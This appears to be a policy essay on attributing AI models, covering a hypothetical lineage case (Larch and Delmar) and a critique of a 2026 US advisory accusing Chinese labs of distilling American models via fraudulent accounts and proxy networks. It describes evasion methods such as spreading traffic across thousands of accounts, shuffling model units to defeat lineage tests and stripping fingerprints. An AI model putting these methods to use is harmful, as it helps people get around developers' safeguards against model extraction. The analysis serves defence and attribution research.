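A government accused of hacking usually denies it and carries on. An accusation could hurt Delmar much more, because its customers might leave and its lenders might ask for their money back before anyone had checked the evidence. If the agency were wrong, a correction a month later might come too late. The minister also has less need to apply pressure in public, because a company subject to the minister's laws is much easier to question than a foreign army.

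An accusation would also limit the damage less than it can after a cyber-attack. Mandiant's report forced APT1 to replace servers and domains that defenders could now recognise. Nobody can recall Larch, and it would work just as well after the minister named Delmar. The agency can warn users about Larch's weaknesses without saying who trained it. The remaining reasons to name Delmar are to set a norm, deter the next developer and prepare for legal action, and the minister could do all three a few months later. Waiting would be more dangerous if Delmar were about to release a second model.

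The agency should also consider how much to say about its methods. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* quotes a researcher who says that disclosure "forces attackers to improve, which has a cost". An intruder may have to build new tools and infrastructure. But a developer who learns that the agency compares the order of a model's units can shuffle the units with almost no effort before the next anonymous release.

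Keeping the published lineage tests secret would achieve little, since anyone can read how they work. But if Ostby had marked its model with a secret string as a fingerprint, publishing the string would help others remove the mark. Ostby could instead let an outside laboratory check for the mark in confidence, and the agency could publish the laboratory's conclusion. Readers would then have to trust the laboratory, so the agency should use a public test whenever one is good enough.

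### Licence, theft and treaty

How sure the minister should be depends on the harm that each kind of mistake would do. Let *C* be the harm from naming an innocent party, *B* the harm from staying silent about a guilty one, and *p* the probability that the suspect is responsible. If those are the only two choices, naming does less expected harm when:

p > C / (B + C)

If a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as silence, the minister should be more than 90% sure. The agency is 81% sure, so naming Delmar makes sense only if a false accusation would do less than about four times as much harm as silence. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and a private approach is often better than either choice. The formula mainly shows why one threshold cannot suit every purpose. The thresholds in this table are judgements based on the same reasoning, not existing rules.

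| Purpose | Enough to act in private | Enough to name someone in public |
|---|---|---|
| Licence claim | A lineage match and a plausible suspect | A court ruling, or near certainty about who broke the licence |
| Theft | A small but real chance that a company has lost a model | Criminal charges against the suspected thief |
| Suspected treaty breach | A roughly even chance that a breach occurred | At least "very likely", with high confidence and evidence that other governments can check |

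Staying silent about a licence claim does little harm. Ostby would go without credit for a while, but could write to Delmar and later sue. Civil courts in many countries need only decide that a claim is more likely true than not, but they hear the defendant first. A minister who names a developer at a press conference does so without that hearing, and should therefore be much surer. Ostby would also need to prove more than descent. If the licence requires credit only from people who distribute the model, Delmar may not have broken it, because the engineer posted Larch without permission.

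In a theft case, the agency should tell the possible victims first. If there were even a one in five chance that intruders had taken Larch from Delmar, the agency should warn Delmar immediately, because the intruders might still be in its network. If the alarm were false, Delmar would lose a few days to checking. Naming Delmar in public would not help catch the thief and might embarrass Delmar. Investigators would need evidence of who copied the file, such as access logs, to accuse a thief, and the weights cannot provide that. The government should normally wait for charges before going public, so that it doesn't warn the suspect or prejudice a trial.

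A suspected treaty breach is the hardest case, because both silence and a false accusation could do serious harm. Suppose a treaty required governments to declare any training that used more than 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Delmar's government had declared nothing. If other members thought nobody would object, they might stop declaring their training too. But falsely accusing Delmar could also wreck the treaty.

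The lineage test would not help much here. The agency's engineers estimated Larch's extra training at between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so they could not tell from the weights whether it had crossed the limit. The agency would need records of which chips Delmar used and for how long. It would also have to show what Delmar's government knew or did. Egloff and Smeets reproduce a ten-step scale by Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar, that runs from states that help stop an operation to states that take part in it. A government that knew about the training and ignored it would be near the lower end. Whether it had broken the treaty would depend on whether the treaty required it to police private companies.

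The accusing government could first ask for an explanation or an inspection, which requires much less certainty than an accusation. If Delmar's government refused, the accuser could put pressure on it by announcing the refusal, without claiming more than the evidence supports.

The minister can handle Delmar in a similar way. The agency should publish its finding that Larch almost certainly descends from Ostby's model, and say it is still investigating who did the later training. Before naming Delmar, it should offer the right of reply that RAND proposed, if that would not expose the informant. It should also prepare a statement in case a journalist gets Delmar's name first, since Egloff and Smeets warn that media pressure can quickly narrow a government's choices.

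## A government attribution of AI companies: the 2026 distillation advisory

In September 2026, three American security agencies publicly accused six Chinese developers of training their models on answers from American ones. The accusation appeared in a cybersecurity advisory, a kind of document that normally warns about hackers. Everybody knew who had made the Chinese models, so the accusation was about how the companies had trained them. Part of the accusation concerns network traffic, which cyber investigators know how to trace, but the rest concerns what happened inside the companies' training runs, where investigators have much less experience.

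### What Anthropic saw

The public case began with Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a statement published on 23 February. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories had gone through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

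Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, so a single account might not have stood out. Anthropic looked for coordination across accounts. A single request that Claude act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of linked accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

Anthropic attributed each campaign to a laboratory with "high confidence". The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers through metadata (technical details that accompany a request). For Moonshot AI, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its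 traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

This is ordinary cyber attribution, and the evidence is fairly good for its kind. CrowdStrike used similar slips to link a nickname to an army unit. The proxy services are like Karen's computer in Lin's example, and the metadata let Anthropic trace the activity beyond them. But Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the addresses, account records or names, so outsiders cannot check the match. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same statement to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

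Other companies gave it some support. Anthropic says industry partners had seen the same actors in some cases. The same month, OpenAI told members of Congress that it had evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, so their agreement makes the claim somewhat more credible, though both would benefit if the US government acted against DeepSeek.

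### From a memorandum to a cyber advisory

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum about distillation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), it committed the government to sharing intelligence with American companies, helping them coordinate, developing defences with them and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Kratsios also conceded that distilled models do not fully replicate the originals, although they can match them on selected benchmarks at lower cost.

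Kratsios named no company. The memorandum blamed foreign entities "principally based in China", which describes only their location. On the first day of press coverage, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed actors", a claim about who supports them. That change in wording lost Lin's distinction between a perpetrator and an adversary.

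The government was more specific in private. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the State Department reportedly told its diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies in Anthropic's statement. It also sent Beijing a formal message.

The public accusation followed on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps protect civilian networks) and the FBI. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, the company behind Ox Alpha, to the three companies named earlier, and accused all six of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

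The agencies state nearly all of this as fact, including that DeepSeek ran an organised campaign, that it used the results to train its R1 and V3 models, and that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development work. They use "likely" for only one judgement, that the Chinese government knew. If they use the word as Directive 203 defines it, they put the probability at 55–80%. Neither the summary nor the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot give a confidence level.

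"Knowledge" is also a modest charge, because a government can know what a company is doing without ordering or helping it. The agencies do not say exactly what officials knew. The officials might have known that engineers were using Claude without knowing about fraudulent accounts.

The evidence in the attribution section is mainly lists. For DeepSeek, the agencies list 12 American models and nine kinds of capability, such as "Writing using CoT drafts" (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written-out reasoning). They do not say where the lists came from. The labels would be strong evidence for training if the agencies took them from DeepSeek's internal files, but much weaker evidence if they inferred them from the wording of requests.

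Some readers added their own caution when describing the findings. WaterISAC (2026), which shares security information among water utilities, introduces them with the word "allege" in its notice about the advisory.

### Asking questions and training on the answers

The accusation combines several claims that need different evidence. The middle column of this table is an inference about what would settle each one.

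| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What the accusers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts sent Claude unusual requests | Anthropic's logs | Totals and a description of the traffic |
| The accounts worked for DeepSeek | Metadata, payments, staff identities | The kinds of evidence, but not the evidence |
| DeepSeek trained models on the answers | Its datasets, internal messages or a witness | A statement that it did |
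| The answers went into R1 and V3 | Dated training records | A statement, with dates that conflict |
| The answers made a large difference | Training runs with and without them | An inference from the scale of the campaigns |
| The Chinese government knew | Intercepts or informants | The word "likely" |

A company can query a model without training on its answers. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. That would also produce many exchanges, even if MiniMax never used them to train its model. A company can also obtain a model's answers for training without querying it, for example by buying them from a proxy service that kept copies.

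Anthropic was sometimes careful about this difference. It saw DeepSeek's accounts ask Claude for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, and inferred that the purpose was "likely" to train DeepSeek's models to avoid such topics. In its opening lines, however, Anthropic stated the purpose of all three campaigns as fact. The agencies went further by naming the finished products.

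It is harder still to show that the answers made much difference. The agencies argue that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is central to the companies' work. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company gained from them. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's statement, and MiniMax for about four-fifths. DeepSeek could still have benefited, because Bengio and colleagues report distillation with as few as 1,000 examples, and DeepSeek may have taken far more from other companies.

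In April, Helen Toner reached a more limited conclusion in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and was on OpenAI's board until 2023. She said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that public information did not show how much it helped them. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they kept pace, since it can only speed up or replace parts of the training process.

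Just Security's article agrees that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory, even though the article argues for sanctions. Its author had already proposed sanctions in March, in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which also accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much laboratories gain from distillation.

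All three assessments are older than the advisory, and the agencies may know more. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and a message between two DeepSeek engineers could settle the claim about training, which Anthropic's logs cannot. The agency might lose its source if it published the message. But the advisory could have given a confidence level without exposing anyone, and readers would then have known whether the claim rested on such a source or on guesswork from the traffic.

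### Twelve models and two release dates

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled the 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when most of the 12 models did not yet exist. The table compares ten of the 12 with DeepSeek's later releases.

| American model | Released | First R1 or V3 version released afterwards |
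|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
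| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 (a trial version came out the same day) |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI has not sold models under those exact names. The agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini by the first, and GPT-4.1 nano by the second.

At least eight of the 12 therefore cannot have helped to train the original R1. The most charitable explanation is that the agencies used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models, including later versions. The entry on MiniMax supports this reading, because it lists Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, as a source for M2, which MiniMax had released in October. The agencies may have used "M2" to include M2.1, an updated version that MiniMax released in December.

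This explanation doesn't fully resolve the problem with the sentence about DeepSeek. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so nobody outside the American companies could normally have distilled them by "mid-2025". Most of the list is therefore wrong if the agencies meant the original models, and the period is wrong if they meant later versions.

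Moonshot's list is also odd. It names one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that permits almost any use, so it is hard to see what restricted capability Moonshot could have extracted from it. These details would make sense if somebody had compiled the lists from usage records, copying the names that appeared there. In that case, the lists show which models a company used, and the agencies inferred the link to a particular product.

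The mistake matters more than the wrong birthday in CrowdStrike's report because it affects the claim itself. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, saying it omits the cost of distilled data. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one of the small GPT models were available when DeepSeek published that figure in its V3 technical report in December 2024, so most of the list has no bearing on it. DeepSeek also stated in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

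None of this weakens the evidence that DeepSeek's staff queried American models. The agencies could have stated that claim with high confidence and added, as a separate judgement, that DeepSeek had likely used some of the answers in later versions of V3 and R1.

They may not have needed the second claim. Just Security's earlier article proposes putting the companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. A listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. The article treats the use of thousands of fraudulent accounts as sufficient, whatever DeepSeek did with the answers.

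### The replies from Beijing

China's embassy had already called the April accusation "pure slander", according to a headline in PC Gamer. On 9 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", according to Chan's Associated Press report, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Mao attributed China's progress to self-reliance. She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

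Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless but also described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

Neither reply, as reported, addresses the fraudulent accounts or the conflicting dates, though the dates were the easiest point to attack. The commerce ministry has a point about the technique, since Anthropic and the agencies both accept that distillation is legitimate in itself, and Toner notes that American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic and the agencies object to distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. Toner describes this as a breach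 of contract and thinks it might, in some cases, also amount to taking trade secrets. The argument that everybody distils is therefore a fair response to anyone who treats signs of distillation as proof of theft, but it does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

The timing gave each side reason to doubt the other's motives. The April memorandum came shortly before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, and the advisory came weeks before planned talks between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai read the memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's open models. The centre may be right about the motive, but the accusation could still be true.

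### What the published weights could show

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, so investigators could examine the models as well as the traffic. The lineage test that linked Miqu to Llama 2 cannot detect distillation, so investigators would have to look for similarities in behaviour.

The nearest published evidence concerns a different pair of companies, NVIDIA and Alibaba. In August 2026, Chang and colleagues, from Cisco and the fingerprinting company VAIL, asked whether NVIDIA's Nemotron models still resemble Alibaba's Qwen models, on which NVIDIA built many of them. Cisco compared weights, using a collection of 184 models, and VAIL compared behaviour across 1,159 models. VAIL gave each model the same input, approximated the model's response with a linear formula, and compared the sizes of the formulas' eigenvalues, which summarise how each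 formula stretches its input.

For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in the collection (15 for Cisco and 100 for VAIL) and counted how many were Qwen models. They then compared Qwen's share of those similar models with its share of the whole collection.

| Nemotron models built on | Qwen's share of similar models, by weights | Qwen's share of similar models, by behaviour |
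|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama weights | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| *Qwen's share of the whole collection* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Nemotron models with Qwen ancestors had 1.74 times as many Qwen neighbours as expected by chance when compared by weights (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02), and 1.89 times as many when compared by behaviour (1.53 to 2.24). Google's models had exactly the expected number of Qwen neighbours by behaviour, and Meta's had far fewer. For all Nemotron models together, the ratio by weights was only 1.27, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.56 that includes 1, the ratio expected by chance.

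The researchers also tested whether the three groups fall in the order shown. They shuffled the models' scores among the groups 100,000 times and counted how often chance produced an order at least as clear. This never happened for the scores by weights (p = 0.00001) and happened once for the scores by behaviour (p = 0.00002).

The middle row is the most relevant to the advisory. NVIDIA trained these models from its own weights but has documented using Qwen models to generate training data. The agencies allege the same relationship between Claude and DeepSeek's models. The group has about 1.37 times as many Qwen neighbours as expected when models are compared by behaviour, but no more than expected when they are compared by weights. Training on Qwen's answers could produce this pattern.

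Chang and colleagues suggest that explanation but accept that they cannot separate it from luck or from differences between the two collections or the two measurements. The behavioural group contains only ten models, whose shares ranged from 1% to 38%, and the researchers did not test whether its average differs from the expected share. They also note that they chose the collections by hand, that many of the Nemotron models are closely related, and that the study depends on NVIDIA's documentation being accurate. They describe their results as consistent with the documented history and do not claim to reconstruct it.

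So a behavioural comparison can probably detect family relationships across dozens of models when investigators already know which models are related. The agencies' claim about one company, one product and a list of teacher models is much harder to establish.

Comparing Claude with several DeepSeek releases would be a better test for distillation than comparing it with one. This is an inference from the study, and nobody appears to have tried it. Anthropic could compute a fingerprint of Claude Sonnet 4 and measure its similarity to the original V3, which cannot have learned from Sonnet 4, and to V3.1, which could have. If the similarity rose from 0.40 to 0.52, to use invented figures, investigators would need to know how much more similar other companies' models became to Claude over the same months. If the similarity of those models rose by 0.10, distillation could account for only the remaining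 0.02. Models may well converge like this, because people post Claude's answers online and AI companies train their models on text from the web.

### What theory rules out

One theoretical result might seem to make attributing models pointless. In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) ask whether an investigator who sees only a model's outputs can identify the model. They describe a model by the set of texts it can produce, and use a standard from 1967 work by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold. Under this standard, the investigator sees an endless sequence of texts that eventually includes every text the model can produce, and succeeds if they at some point settle on the right model and never change their answer.

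Under this standard, the investigator can always succeed if the list of suspects is finite, each suspect can produce a different set of texts, and probabilities play no part. With an infinite list, the investigator can fail, because a narrower model might account for every text seen so far. Cebrian and colleagues' new result is that when probabilities do play a part, the investigator can fail with only two suspects.

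Their example uses two models that can write only strings of the letter x. Both can write a string of any length, but with different probabilities. The first writes "x" and "xx" with probability 3/8 each, while the second writes "x" with probability 5/8 and "xx" with probability 1/8. Gold's standard lets an adversary choose the order of the texts, so the adversary shows "x", then "xx", then "xxx", and so on. The sequence would be the same for either model, so the investigator never learns which one produced it.

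The result depends entirely on the adversary. If the investigator instead drew 100 outputs at random, the first model would write a single x about 38 times and the second about 63 times. Guessing from that count alone would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples would change the outcome, but in their summary they still call attribution "provably impossible" in realistic settings, a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

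The theorem is also about tracing a text to the model that wrote it, whereas the agencies claim to know which teacher model a student model learned from. Anyone with DeepSeek's weights can choose the questions, repeat them as often as necessary and read the exact probability of every answer, without an adversary controlling what they see.

They also counted possible models, starting from the 359 language models and 112 datasets known in January 2025. Fine-tuning each open model on at most one dataset would give more than 30,000 possible models, a number that had been doubling about every six months. Allowing up to three datasets each would give nearly 10 million. Most of these models don't exist, but the count shows how many intermediaries could stand between Claude and a student model. If a laboratory trained on text from an open model that had learned from Claude, its product might resemble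 Claude even though the laboratory had never sent Claude a request.

### Marking the answers

The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. The same method could produce the evidence the advisory lacks, though this too is an inference, since the agencies propose it only as a defence.

Suppose Anthropic picked 20 unusual questions that suspected accounts were likely to ask, each with two equally good answers. For each question, it would toss a coin to decide which answer those accounts received, and record the result. A model that had never trained on these answers would prefer the recorded one about ten times out of 20, and would match all 20 by luck about once in a million. A full match would therefore be evidence, with a known error rate, that a model had been trained on the answers and not just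 that the accounts had asked the questions.

The method would miss many real cases. A few answers among billions of tokens may leave no trace, and the agencies report that the companies already check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. A match could also point to the wrong company, because proxy networks mix customers and might sell one customer's answers to another.

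Outsiders would also have to believe that Anthropic had recorded the coin tosses before it looked at the suspect model. Anthropic could deposit the record with a university laboratory in advance and let the laboratory run the comparison. DeepSeek could then dispute the result by repeating the test on its own published weights, whereas a list of models in an advisory gives it no test to repeat.
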